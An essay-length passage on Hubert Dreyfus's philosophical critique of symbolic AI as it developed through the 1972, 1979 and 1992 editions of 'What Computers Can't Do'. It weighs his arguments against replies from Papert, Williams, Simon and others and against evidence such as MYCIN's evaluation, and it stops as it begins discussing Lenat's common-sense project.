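# Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI in its 1972, 1979 and 1992 editions

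## The 1972 book and the programs it attacked

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued that nobody could reproduce human intelligence by programming a computer with facts and rules. He first made the case in the 1960s, against the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), and kept revising it for almost thirty years. He attacked what is now called symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by having a computer apply rules to symbols that stand for facts. He started from phenomenology, a school of philosophy that begins with close description of how people experience the world, and drew above all on the phenomenologists Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

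In the early 1960s Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), his students told him that Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory there was making those theories obsolete. Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon objected to his report, but RAND released it in December 1965. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to the alchemists, who had such success distilling quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

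The report grew into a book. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) covered ten years of research, then the assumptions that he thought kept researchers hopeful, then his alternative account of intelligence. For the 1979 edition he wrote a long new introduction about more recent work. Dreyfus (1992) added another introduction when a new publisher reissued the book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. That edition puts the newest material first, with the 1992 introduction beginning on p. ix, the 1979 introduction on p. 1, and the 1972 text, its chapter titles unchanged, on p. 67.

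### What the optimists had to go on

In 1957 Simon announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and he made some predictions for the next ten years. The 1972 edition lists three of them on pp. xxix–xxx. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about what programs are like. (A fourth, about music of real aesthetic value, appears in the 1965 report but not in the book's list.)

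Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs for 38 of 52 theorems in elementary logic from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but do not guarantee a solution, rather than trying every possible proof. Newell and Simon had watched students do the same with logic exercises, for example by always trying to replace a longer expression with a shorter one. Perhaps what people called intuition was just a collection of such rules.

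With the General Problem Solver (GPS), begun in 1957, Newell and Simon tried to separate the heuristics from logic so that they would work on many kinds of problem. Their example, which Dreyfus quotes on pp. xxiv–xxv of the 1972 edition, is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't work without a new battery, so getting it to work becomes a new goal. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know that the parent needs one. This is a difference of communication, which a telephone can remove. Each obstacle becomes a smaller problem of the same form. Newell and Simon called this method means-ends analysis, and added that it helps to remove the difficult differences first, even if that creates easier ones. GPS itself solved puzzles, such as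 getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating anyone, rather than everyday problems like the parent's.

Researchers also had an argument for the programs that did not depend on a timetable. A digital computer can carry out any process that can be specified as exact steps on discrete symbols. Edward Feigenbaum, another early researcher, wrote that human thinking is information processing in the nervous system and that science can explain it completely, so a computer can run it. In their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman admitted that existing programs were at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, but nobody had produced any evidence or proof that programs could not move up it. Minsky expected a substantial solution "within a generation", a prediction Dreyfus quotes against him on p. x of the 1992 edition.

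### Early success, then a stall

Dreyfus first attacked AI's record. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he saw dramatic early success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns. He thought pattern recognition had started later and soon stalled. Machine translation was his clearest example. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary that replaced Russian words with English ones, and many researchers thought full translation would soon follow. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation according to Dreyfus's 1965 figure, or about $20 million according to his 1972 book. By then he could also cite a 1966 report by a National Academy of Sciences advisory committee, which saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

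Translation required knowledge of the world that a bigger dictionary would not have supplied. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on translation himself, gave the example of "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. Readers immediately take "pen" to mean a playpen rather than a writing pen because they know roughly how big these things are. A machine would need a universal encyclopedia to have all such knowledge, an idea Bar-Hillel dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus added that even with the encyclopedia in its memory, the machine would still have to find the relevant entry.

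The longest reply came from Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) flatly denied that AI had stagnated. He pointed out that Dreyfus had read mostly the classic early papers, and so saw early successes and nothing after them. He compared AI to aviation. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later contributors might be metallurgists who could not fly at all, and an onlooker who judged them by whether they flew would think the field was in decline. Papert also asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, a question Dreyfus had never raised.

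These are good points, and the one about capacity is very good. One cannot conclude much about every possible digital computer from a few small programs on the machines of the 1950s. Still, the points do not answer the case of translation, which had received real money and faced a specific obstacle, the resolution of ambiguity, which Papert himself called a serious problem.

### Four assumptions

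Dreyfus devotes the second part of the book to why researchers were so optimistic when their results were so thin. He argues that they took four things for granted, and that these assumptions made every setback look temporary.

The *biological* assumption (from p. 71 of the 1972 edition) is that the brain, at some level, works by discrete on/off operations. Dreyfus argued against it using the physiology of the day. Where nerve cells meet, incoming signals of different strengths add up by degrees before any pulse fires, which looks more like an analogue device, one that works with continuous quantities. This removes one reason for thinking that the brain is a digital computer. But a digital computer might still be able to do what the brain does, since it can approximate a continuous process, and Dreyfus accepted this.

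The next assumption, the *psychological* one (p. 75), is that the mind works on bits of information by formal rules, so that a program can serve as a theory of how people think. This was the premise of cognitive simulation, which meant writing programs that copy the steps people report taking when they solve problems. Newell and Simon had a subject think aloud over logic problems and compared the transcript with the steps GPS took. By their own count, the program explained the subject's behaviour with five exceptions. In one, the subject went back and corrected an earlier use of a rule, and nothing in GPS corresponded to that. Dreyfus remarked that Galileo did not offer a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

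That is a harsh standard for a first attempt to model one person's reasoning line by line. His criticism of planning was stronger. To let a program plan, Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted the twelve rules of the logic into eight "essential" ones, which change an expression a lot, and four "inessential" ones. Recognizing which rules were essential was the clever part, and the programmers did it before the program started.

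A researcher could give up all claims about how people think and still keep the *epistemological* assumption (p. 101), that rules that hold regardless of context can express whatever people understand. Brey notes that this assumption alone would be enough to save the project. Its defenders could point to physics, where equations describe the motion of the planets even though the planets don't solve equations. Dreyfus answered that equations for the matter in a brain would describe a physical object, and would not be rules for making sense of a sentence. Rules for intelligent behaviour also lead to a regress, because someone has to know when a rule applies, and a second rule that settles this needs a third. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Dreyfus held that people escape the regress because at some point they simply go on in the way their shared practice has taught them.

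The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in November 1973, agreed that such stopping points exist. But he could not see why they had to remain inexplicable or, if they could be explained, why they could not be built into a machine. The regress argument cannot answer this objection, because a machine's rules also end somewhere, in circuits that just act.

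The last assumption is the *ontological* one (p. 118), that the world itself consists of separate, determinate facts that do not depend on the situation. Dreyfus thought this the deepest mistake. As Williams read p. 136, Dreyfus held that nothing counts as a fact until a situation makes it relevant. His example from 1965 is a bet on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past form are usually enough to go on, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have had a fight with the owner. A machine never finishes if it checks every such possibility, but if it rules them out in advance, it will sometimes lose to an intelligent human.

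Papert called this the "superhuman human" fallacy. Every real gambler also overlooks the goldenrod sometimes, so the argument shows only that machines would share a human failing. Papert's reply fully rebuts the argument as a proof of impossibility, but it doesn't explain how a person who does think of the goldenrod does so without first considering a thousand irrelevant things.

### Zeroing in, and what makes it possible

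Dreyfus called that ability *zeroing in*, which means going straight to what matters in a situation without listing and rejecting the alternatives. He found it in a transcript that Newell and Simon had published, where a chess player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended and only then works through moves and replies one at a time. Programs did the second activity, which Dreyfus called *counting out*, but that left open how the player had noticed the rook.

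Simon answered that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search was fast and accurate, the player would stop it at the rook and continue slowly and consciously. If it was poor, he asked, what would a conscious version of the same search add? This argument works against the idea that the same search runs throughout, but not against the idea that the unconscious process is of some other kind that a computer could also run. Papert was right to warn that introspection is a bad guide here, since nobody looking at a blue sky notices the separate receptors in the retina.

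In the third part of the book, Dreyfus tried to explain what zeroing in depends on. He began with the body (chapter 7, from p. 147), an argument that was largely new. In the 1965 report he had mentioned it in a footnote on p. 59 and declined to defend it. He now argued that people meet an object with a rough expectation of the whole, which the details fill in, rather than building it up from features they have already identified. In much the same way, a listener hears each note as part of a melody. Such expectations belong to bodily skills, to a readiness to move, handle and explore, and a skill learned with one sense or limb carries over to another. On pp. 148–149 he suggested that detached, logical intelligence derives from these "lower" forms and remains guided by them.

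Dreyfus uses the term *situation* (chapter 8) for the setting in which people already find themselves, which their purposes have organised before they start to think. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who may be a mile off, and neither needs a definition of "near". Human *needs* (chapter 9) organise the situation. These often begin as a vague sense that something is wrong, and a person finds out what the need was only after discovering what relieves it, whereas a programmer has to state the goal at the outset.

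Williams criticized this part in The New York Review of Books, calling phrases such as "derived from" and "guided by" sheer bluff until somebody supplied a mechanism. He also found "zeroing in" ambiguous. Sometimes it means finding the relevant features of a problem, in which case saying that machines can't do it is just saying that they can't solve the problem. Sometimes it means the experience of a scene falling into place, and nothing shows that a machine would need that experience. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the 1972 book. It leaves Dreyfus with a description of something people do and a fair complaint that the programs of his day did not do it.

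### The four areas

In the book's conclusion (p. 292 of the 1992 edition), Dreyfus sorted intelligent behaviour into four areas, in a chart he first drew up for the 1965 report.

| Area | Examples | Could a program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context do not matter | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Yes |
| Simple formal: exact rules, manageable calculation | Nim, tic-tac-toe, proofs by a mechanical procedure, reading a typed page | Yes |
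| Complex formal: exact rules, too many possibilities to go through | Chess, go, large combinatorial problems, complex patterns in noise | In part |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating a natural language, loosely posed problems, varied and distorted patterns | No |

Dreyfus used the chart to deny that the areas form a continuum. If they differ in kind, researchers cannot extrapolate from success in the first two to success in the last. In principle, someone could calculate everything in the complex formal area, but in practice a player has to zero in on promising moves, so Dreyfus expected programs to have only partial success there.

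How firm were the boundaries? In 1965 he had counted checkers as simple formal, on the ground that a program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert did the arithmetic. Take just five legal moves per position, and twenty moves ahead there are

$$5^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{13}$$

possibilities. At one microsecond each, that is about three years for a single turn. So checkers differed from the harder games in degree, and the program that played it well was evidence that a machine could get by without exhausting the possibilities. Papert's wider complaint was that Dreyfus asked only whether computers can or cannot do a thing, never how well, or with how large a machine. The non-formal row does not depend on the checkers mistake, but it had no independent proof behind it either.

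### What he allowed, and the replies

Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not construct an artificial embodied agent out of components sufficiently like those of a human being, as Oettinger quotes him in the preface to the 1972 edition (p. xii). He directed his criticism at digital computers running formal rules. He said he was criticising the philosophical assumptions of Simon, Minsky and their co-workers, and he granted the value of their technical work. In 1965 he had recommended that people and computers divide the work, with the person finding the promising area and the computer counting out the details.

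Williams thought that the first concession gave away more than Dreyfus realised. If engineers did construct an artificial organism, they would understand how its structure produces its behaviour, and with a precise enough account of that structure, it is unclear why they could not, in principle, model it on a digital machine. Dreyfus had anticipated this objection in 1965. He wrote that such a model would be processing information about the chemistry of the device, not the information that the device itself processes. He also argued that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take a prohibitive amount of time. The first point matters to a psychologist who wants a theory of thinking, but much less to an engineer who wants the behaviour. The second describes a practical obstacle, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the book's title, *What Computers Can't Do*.

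Papert's other main charge was the "unthinkable" fallacy: Dreyfus could not imagine a procedure, so he declared that there was none. Dreyfus had argued, for instance, that each word in a sentence gets its meaning from the context while the context gets its meaning from the words, so that a machine that needs everything determinate would go round in a circle. Papert answered with a pair of equations:

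$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

In a pair of simultaneous equations, neither unknown can be fixed before the other, yet schoolchildren can find both. The circle is therefore not a logical obstacle. Language is still not easy because, unlike in algebra, no one has already written down the equations.

Some of Papert's other criticisms were stronger. Dreyfus had claimed that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, would register the lines as equal. Papert knew of programs that produced an illusion in the same direction. Dreyfus had also claimed that a machine could not interpret a flat drawing of a transparent cube as a solid facing first one way and then the other. But a program by Adolfo Guzman at MIT already combined ambiguous local cues to interpret a whole scene as solid objects, and Papert thought adapting it to the cube would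 be trivial.

Papert wrote his criticisms four years before the book appeared, in response to the 1965 report and two later articles, and Dreyfus took account of some of them. Papert had complained that Dreyfus ignored recent work done within ten miles of his own office. The second chapter of the 1972 edition covers programs from 1962 to 1967, including two that Papert had named, by Thomas Evans and Ross Quillian. But on p. xxx Dreyfus again mocks the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for hailing a computer's "new" proof of an elementary theorem about isosceles triangles, although Papert had shown that Ashby was praising the proof's simplicity and that it came from rules Minsky had tried out by hand. In the acknowledgments, Dreyfus lists Papert among the readers without whose help, he says, the book would have been easier to read but also easier to dismiss.

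## The 1979 edition on micro-worlds, frames and expert systems

The 1972 book's survey of AI stopped at 1967. Bruce Buchanan, an AI researcher at Stanford, complained in *Computing Reviews* that a critic of a growing field ought to mention the most recent third of its work. He thought it dishonest to call the book a critique of AI when it dwelt on early translation programs and left out newer ones that took account of meaning and context. Dreyfus quotes the review on p. 4 of the 1979 edition's 66-page introduction and devotes much of that introduction to answering it.

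Dreyfus added two periods to the history, 1967–72 and 1972–77, which he said would have been Chapters 3 and 4 of a rewritten book. He left the old text almost intact, reworking only murky or misleading passages, because he thought the newer research confirmed its argument. He admitted fault over one kind of program (p. 5). MATHLAB manipulated algebraic expressions, DENDRAL worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometer readings, and he agreed that both were excellent. But they succeeded by staying inside a narrow field, and nobody had offered them as steps towards general intelligence. The programs Buchanan had in mind were more ambitious.

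### A table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote the most admired of them, SHRDLU, at MIT. It simulated a robot arm and some coloured blocks, and a person could type requests and questions in ordinary English. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid" and there were three pyramids, the program printed "I don't understand which pyramid you mean". Later, after one pyramid had come up, it treated "the pyramid" as referring to that one. When asked whether the table could pick up blocks, it printed "No". To carry out "pick up a big red block", it matched "pick up" with a stored procedure, ran tests for "big", "red" and "block" to find the object, and moved a green block out of the way before lifting the red one.

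This was possible because SHRDLU worked in a *micro-world*, a small artificial domain in which the programmer fixes everything relevant in advance. Minsky and Papert admitted in a 1970 memo that a micro-world was a "fairyland", and that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. They still expected that micro-worlds could be combined into a broader understanding. In their example, a child called Janet tells another child that the ball isn't very good and offers a lollipop for it. To follow even this, a reader needs some idea of owning, bargaining, persuading, wanting, and how the value of food compares with the value of toys. Minsky and Papert thought the list of such concepts was "only large" rather than endless, and that new ones would eventually become harder to find and matter less. There was a precedent in physics, which had made much progress by studying simple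 systems in isolation and then combining them.

Work on vision gave this view some support. Adolfo Guzman's program, which Papert had already cited against Dreyfus, used eight kinds of corner to group the regions of a line drawing into solid objects, but it could not handle shadows. David Waltz added three more kinds of corner and a table of the few thousand ways in which edges, cracks and shadows can physically meet. His program eliminated incompatible combinations step by step until the labels agreed. The added knowledge made the problem easier, and Dreyfus accepted this as a real generalization (pp. 15–18), but only for straight-edged solids. The method relied on corners between straight lines, so it did not work on curved objects.

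His main objection was that a "blocks world" is not a world (pp. 13–14). He used "world" to mean an organised whole of objects, purposes, skills and practices in which human activities make sense. The worlds of theatre and business elaborate the everyday world and presuppose it. An actor, for example, already knows what it is to speak, to pretend and to be paid. A set of facts about blocks presupposes none of this, so Dreyfus saw no reason why adding more such sets would produce the everyday world.

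Dreyfus and Herbert Simon, whom he had attacked for years, disagreed about what SHRDLU would need in order to understand owning. A user told SHRDLU that the blue pyramid was "mine", added a general statement about which blocks the user owned, and then asked, "do I own the box?" SHRDLU correctly printed "No". Simon pointed out that it was only checking for a tag marked "owned". He said it would understand owning a box if it could, for example, recall how it came by the box, look for a receipt, or respond differently to a request to move a box that it didn't own. Dreyfus replied that even this would not be enough unless the program also understood that it could not own anything, since a computer has no more place in the practice of owning than a table does.

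Simon's criticism is more useful because he names things a better program could do. The condition Dreyfus adds is one more fact a programmer could put in. To rule programs out, he needs the stronger claim that nothing outside a practice can understand it, and the example does not establish that. But Dreyfus was right about what happened next. In a 1973 grant proposal, Minsky and Papert conceded that attempts to extend SHRDLU had not gone very far, and blamed the original program's complexity. By 1975 another MIT proposal admitted that extending such abilities to larger worlds had "not proved straightforward".

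Patrick Winston's arch program had a similar weakness. From examples and counterexamples, it produced a description of an arch as a block resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. But Winston had supplied the relations it could use, such as "left-of" and "supported by", and had decided how much each should count. Dreyfus thought this selection was the first stage of learning, and the program left it out (p. 21). The description also left out the fact that people walk through arches. Winston recognised this, and noted that a flat rock serves as a table to a hungry person. He proposed adding descriptions of what things are for, but Dreyfus doubted that anyone could describe walking or eating to a machine without first spelling out much of what people know from having bodies.

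### Frames, chairs and restaurants

By the mid-1970s researchers at MIT were treating everyday knowledge as the central problem. Minsky's 1974 paper *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* proposed storing it in *frames*, which are data structures for typical situations, such as a child's birthday party. The top level of a frame holds whatever is always true of the situation. Below that are slots for the details of a particular case, and each slot can set conditions on what may fill it. A slot for the gift, for example, might accept only things that someone could give to a child. The slots normally start out filled with default values, so the program has assumptions to work from before it has any evidence. The frame can also hold information about what is likely to happen next and what to do if it doesn't.

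Dreyfus called Minsky's frames a step forward (p. 35). In 1972 he had complained that no program used expectations, an idea he took from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. For example, people who see the front of a house expect it to have a back. Husserl held that the mind has a rule for each type of object, specifying which features an object of that type must have and which are merely likely. Dreyfus matched the required features with the top level of a frame and the likely ones with its defaults. But Husserl spent twenty years trying to write out such rules and had to include more and more of a person's knowledge of the world. At seventy-five he called himself "a perpetual beginner" and phenomenology an "infinite task". Dreyfus expected Minsky to run into the same problem.

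One philosopher's failure with pen and paper is weak evidence about what a laboratory could do with computers. Dreyfus's example of the chair (pp. 37–38) is better evidence. Chairs suit people because of how human knees bend, and they belong with tables, desks, and activities such as eating and giving lectures. People know how to sit in deck chairs, dentist's chairs and beanbags, and how to sit properly at an interview or a concert. Dreyfus argued that a program cannot pick out a chair by first finding legs, a seat and a back, because these come in many shapes and people recognise them only as parts of something they already take to be a chair.

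Minsky had considered unusual chairs. A program would start from a few central descriptions of chairs and record how other kinds differ from them. If the shape didn't fit, the mismatch could direct the program to another idea, such as "something one can sit on". For a toy chair, it would turn to the context of play. More generally, *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* offers defaults as a way of "bypassing 'logic'", since a frame may include many details that the situation doesn't specifically justify. On this view, a program can start with a good first guess and revise it, without needing a complete definition of a chair.

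That meets the demand for a definition, but it does not explain how the program gets a good first guess. Dreyfus noted that "something one can sit on" also fits saddles, thrones and toilets. Minsky did not explain how a program would recognise a context of art or play.

Roger Schank at Yale turned frames into *scripts*, each a standard sequence of events. His restaurant script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and leaving), which he built from eleven primitive acts, such as moving an object or transferring possession. If a story mentions only that a customer ordered and later paid, the program can infer that the customer ate. But the script does not specify whether the waitress wore clothes, or whether the customer ate with the mouth or the ear, and Dreyfus took such gaps to show that the program understood nothing about restaurants (p. 43).

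Schank's best reply was that writers usually mention departures from the normal course of events, so a program can rely on the script until the writer mentions one. He also proposed more general *plans*, such as going to where food is, for situations that have no script. Dreyfus objected that the first reply relied on the writer's understanding of what was worth mentioning. It did, but human readers rely on that too, so the objection counts more against a claim that the program understands restaurants than against a claim that it understands stories. Choosing the script was a harder problem. Someone may enter a restaurant to look for change or to hide from the police, and readers do not normally start by expecting a meal and then correct themselves when no menu arrives.

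### The circle and the regress

Winograd's later work came closest to what Dreyfus was asking for. With Daniel Bobrow he was developing KRL, a language for representing knowledge in which descriptions could refer to one another and no feature had to be basic. He illustrated the need for it with the word "bachelor", which does not comfortably fit a bishop or a man who has lived for five years with the mother of his child, although both are unmarried. Winograd concluded that people compare a man with a typical bachelor, and that which features matter depends on the context.

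Dreyfus saw a circularity in how the program would determine the context (pp. 54–55). To recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one, the program must already have picked out the relevant features, but it can pick these out only after it has recognised the situation.

The alternative was to write down fixed facts in advance, which led back to the regress of rules from the 1972 book. In a children's story that Eugene Charniak used at MIT, Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her that Jack already has a kite and will make her "take it back". To see that "it" is the new kite, a reader must know that people who have one of something usually don't want another. This rule doesn't hold for cookies or marbles, though one cookie is enough if it is three feet across, unless the recipient is a cookie monster. Dreyfus held that every such rule comes with an unstated "everything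 else being equal" that nobody can fully spell out (pp. 56–59).

He concluded that people have no such list. They pick up the background through training, much as they learn to swim, or they imagine how they would feel in Jack's place. This is *know-how*, practical skill rather than knowledge that someone can state as facts. He conceded that there may be no decisive argument for this, because any fact he offered as an example of the background would be one that someone could state.

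Neither half of the dilemma is a proof. Waltz's program had already avoided a circle by settling all its labels together, in the manner of Papert's simultaneous equations. But Waltz had a complete table of the possibilities, and nobody had one for birthdays. The regress shows that no finite list covers every case, but people also misjudge presents, and a program with good defaults might do no worse. Dreyfus left the question of whether Winograd faced an obstacle in principle to further research (p. 55).

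Winograd, who had written SHRDLU, came to share much of this pessimism. He had already accepted the comparison with alchemy, but added that the alchemists had gathered data from which chemistry could grow. *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer* (Dreyfus, 1998) recounts that Winograd "lost faith" in AI and began to teach Heidegger in his computer science courses. In 1984 Winograd wrote that the limits on formalizing context made programs with nearly human language understanding impossible "at present – and conceivably forever". His claim concerned formalized context and did not cover every way of using a computer.

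### Rules collected from specialists

Researchers who set aside the question of general intelligence were doing better. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the DENDRAL project, called their work *knowledge engineering*. They interviewed specialists, turned what they learned into rules, and built *expert systems*, programs that apply such rules to one narrow field. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe described in 1976, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Its Rule 85, which Dreyfus prints on p. 28, applies when the culture comes from the blood, the organism is gram-negative (a category from a standard staining test) and rod-shaped, and the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. There is then "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

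Dreyfus called MYCIN one of the most impressive practical programs to date. In one evaluation, a majority of the judges rated its decisions the same as their own, or as good, in 90% of cases. He conceded that rule-based programs can do well wherever someone has fixed in advance what is relevant, and said he had predicted this in his 1972 chart under "complex formal" problems. But he had not listed anything like medicine there. If medicine belonged in that group once someone had listed the relevant findings, the boundary between that group and the non-formal area was less firm than the chart suggested.

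Along with this concession, Dreyfus predicted that wherever expertise depends on experience, there would continue to be "some experts who outperform even the most sophisticated programs" (p. 32). Feigenbaum thought that specialists follow rules they cannot state unaided, and that a careful interviewer can draw these out by going through many specific problems. Dreyfus replied with an argument he developed from chess, that an experienced person sees a new case as similar to earlier ones. He added that a list of separate features does not capture this similarity.

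A better test of MYCIN appeared the same year. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, took ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital and gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment that the patients had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer. (Buchanan, whose review had started the argument, was one of the paper's authors.)

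| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases that missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

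No human prescriber scored higher than MYCIN on any of the three measures. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to conclude that it was better. But the prediction required someone to do better than MYCIN, and nobody in this group did. Dreyfus might have answered that the summaries contained findings a doctor had already noticed and written down, which is what he meant by fixing relevance beforehand. However, the human prescribers worked from the same summaries.

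In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) still maintained that even the most complicated expert systems had failed to reach true expert level "in domains where quality of performance can be verified". In the meningitis study, researchers could check one measure, whether the treatment covered the organism, against later laboratory results. MYCIN and three of the five specialists had perfect scores on it.

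### Japan's Fifth Generation and medicine today

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the plan was to combine a logic-based programming language with new hardware that could very quickly draw inferences from masses of stored knowledge. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote a book urging Americans to respond. John McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) says one of the book's main points was that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s.

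The Dreyfus brothers answered the book in *Mindless Machines*, an essay that Fort Freedom later reposted. They argued that all attempts to duplicate human experts with expert systems were "doomed to failure" because computer scientists had misunderstood how experts work. If they were right, the Japanese project could not achieve its most ambitious goal of building machines with the reasoning power of people.

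Japan's Fifth Generation project did not reach its goal. When the Japanese showed the project's machine in the United States, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that experts were impressed, although it stretched the limits of AI less than they had anticipated. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. In June 1992 The New York Times reported that the project was ending without having met many of its goals, and that the government was offering the software free to anyone (story reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The project did train hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

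The brothers were right about the outcome, but the newspaper attributed it to a change in the computer industry's direction. The technology that seemed a wise choice in 1982 no longer fit that direction ten years later. A project can fail in this way whether or not experts follow rules.

The commercial record is also mixed. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure customers' computer orders, which saved an estimated tens of millions of dollars a year. But large sets of rules were expensive to maintain, and the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in the late 1980s. Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. Expert systems earned money in narrow, stable tasks but did not take over computing, roughly as the 1979 introduction would lead one to expect.

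In medicine, the comparison with physicians now strongly favours the machine. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study from the journal Science in which the system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Unlike MYCIN, MAI-DxO had to select which information to gather next, rather than starting from a finished summary.

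Unlike an expert system, MAI-DxO runs on language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, and nobody wrote its medical knowledge down as rules. Its result therefore doesn't vindicate Feigenbaum's view of expertise. The result also doesn't rule out that some specialist could beat the system, since the physicians in the study were generalists. But Dreyfus predicted that some experts would outperform "even the most sophisticated programs", without limiting this to rule-based ones, and gaps of this size make the prediction look doubtful for diagnosis from a simulated case.

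## The 1992 edition on common-sense databases and neural networks

In the introduction to the 1992 MIT Press reissue (p. ix), Dreyfus wrote that the book no longer took a controversial position in a debate but gave a view of a bygone period of history. The philosopher John Haugeland had named symbolic AI "Good Old-Fashioned AI", or GOFAI, and Dreyfus called it a *degenerating research program*. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos used this term for a program that starts with impressive results in a limited area, runs into problems that its methods can't handle, and loses its researchers once a better approach appears. Dreyfus wrote that nobody had been able to prove GOFAI impossible, but that there was no reason to think it could ever succeed.

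### From novice to expert

Dreyfus described his work since 1965 as a repeatedly revised attempt to justify one intuition, that symbolic AI would eventually fail (p. xi). He had first appealed to holism, arguing that people grasp what is relevant through their involvement in a whole situation, while a program's symbols are separate and detached from any activity. In 1979 he argued that common sense is know-how. In 1992 he admitted that he had lacked an argument against a programmer who accepted that common sense consists of skills but still hoped to represent those skills as facts and rules.

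Dreyfus wrote on p. xii that his brother Stuart had supplied an account of how people acquire skills, which the brothers had published in *Mind Over Machine* (1986). The account has five stages, which Dreyfus illustrated with chess and driving in *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998).

| Stage | What the person does | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies strict rules to context-free features, which anyone can identify without understanding the situation | Exchange pieces whenever the numerical values favour it |
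| Advanced beginner | Notices aspects that depend on the situation and follows looser maxims | Avoid a cramped pawn structure |
| Competent | Chooses a goal and looks at everything in terms of it | In an attack on the king's side, disregard losses on the other side |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | See that now is the time to attack the king's side |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | The right move comes to mind |

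On this account, people rely on rules in the early stages of learning a skill. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reads 10, and a more advanced one listens to the engine. A researcher who asks experts for their rules therefore pushes the experts back to the first two stages, and produces a program that performs like a beginner.

Feigenbaum disagreed. He thought that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by following a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that by the same reasoning, cyclists who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. The analogy shows that people might stop using the rules with practice, but not that they do. The experts' own reports can't settle the question either. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and the main advocate of basing it on logic, warned about introspection in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), much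 as Papert did, because people may recognise a similarity by steps they don't notice.

Critics also asked what could produce intelligent behaviour, if not symbols and rules. Newell and Simon had written that the main evidence for their view was the absence of specific competing hypotheses. In *Mind Over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers suggested that the brain might store holograms of past situations, each paired with a response that had worked. Two holograms can be compared as wholes, without listing shared features. McCarthy objected that recognising similarity also means matching the parts. By 1992 Dreyfus had abandoned the idea, which he called vague, implausible and "not convincing" (p. xiii), since no one had found anything resembling holograms in the brain.

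### Lenat's millions of facts

Douglas Lenat had not given up on symbolic AI. The public television series *The Machine That Changed the World* set him against Dreyfus by cutting between separate interviews. Lenat said his project had a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus thought he had come across as "dubious but ill-informed" (p. xvii), and he used the new introduction to make a better case.

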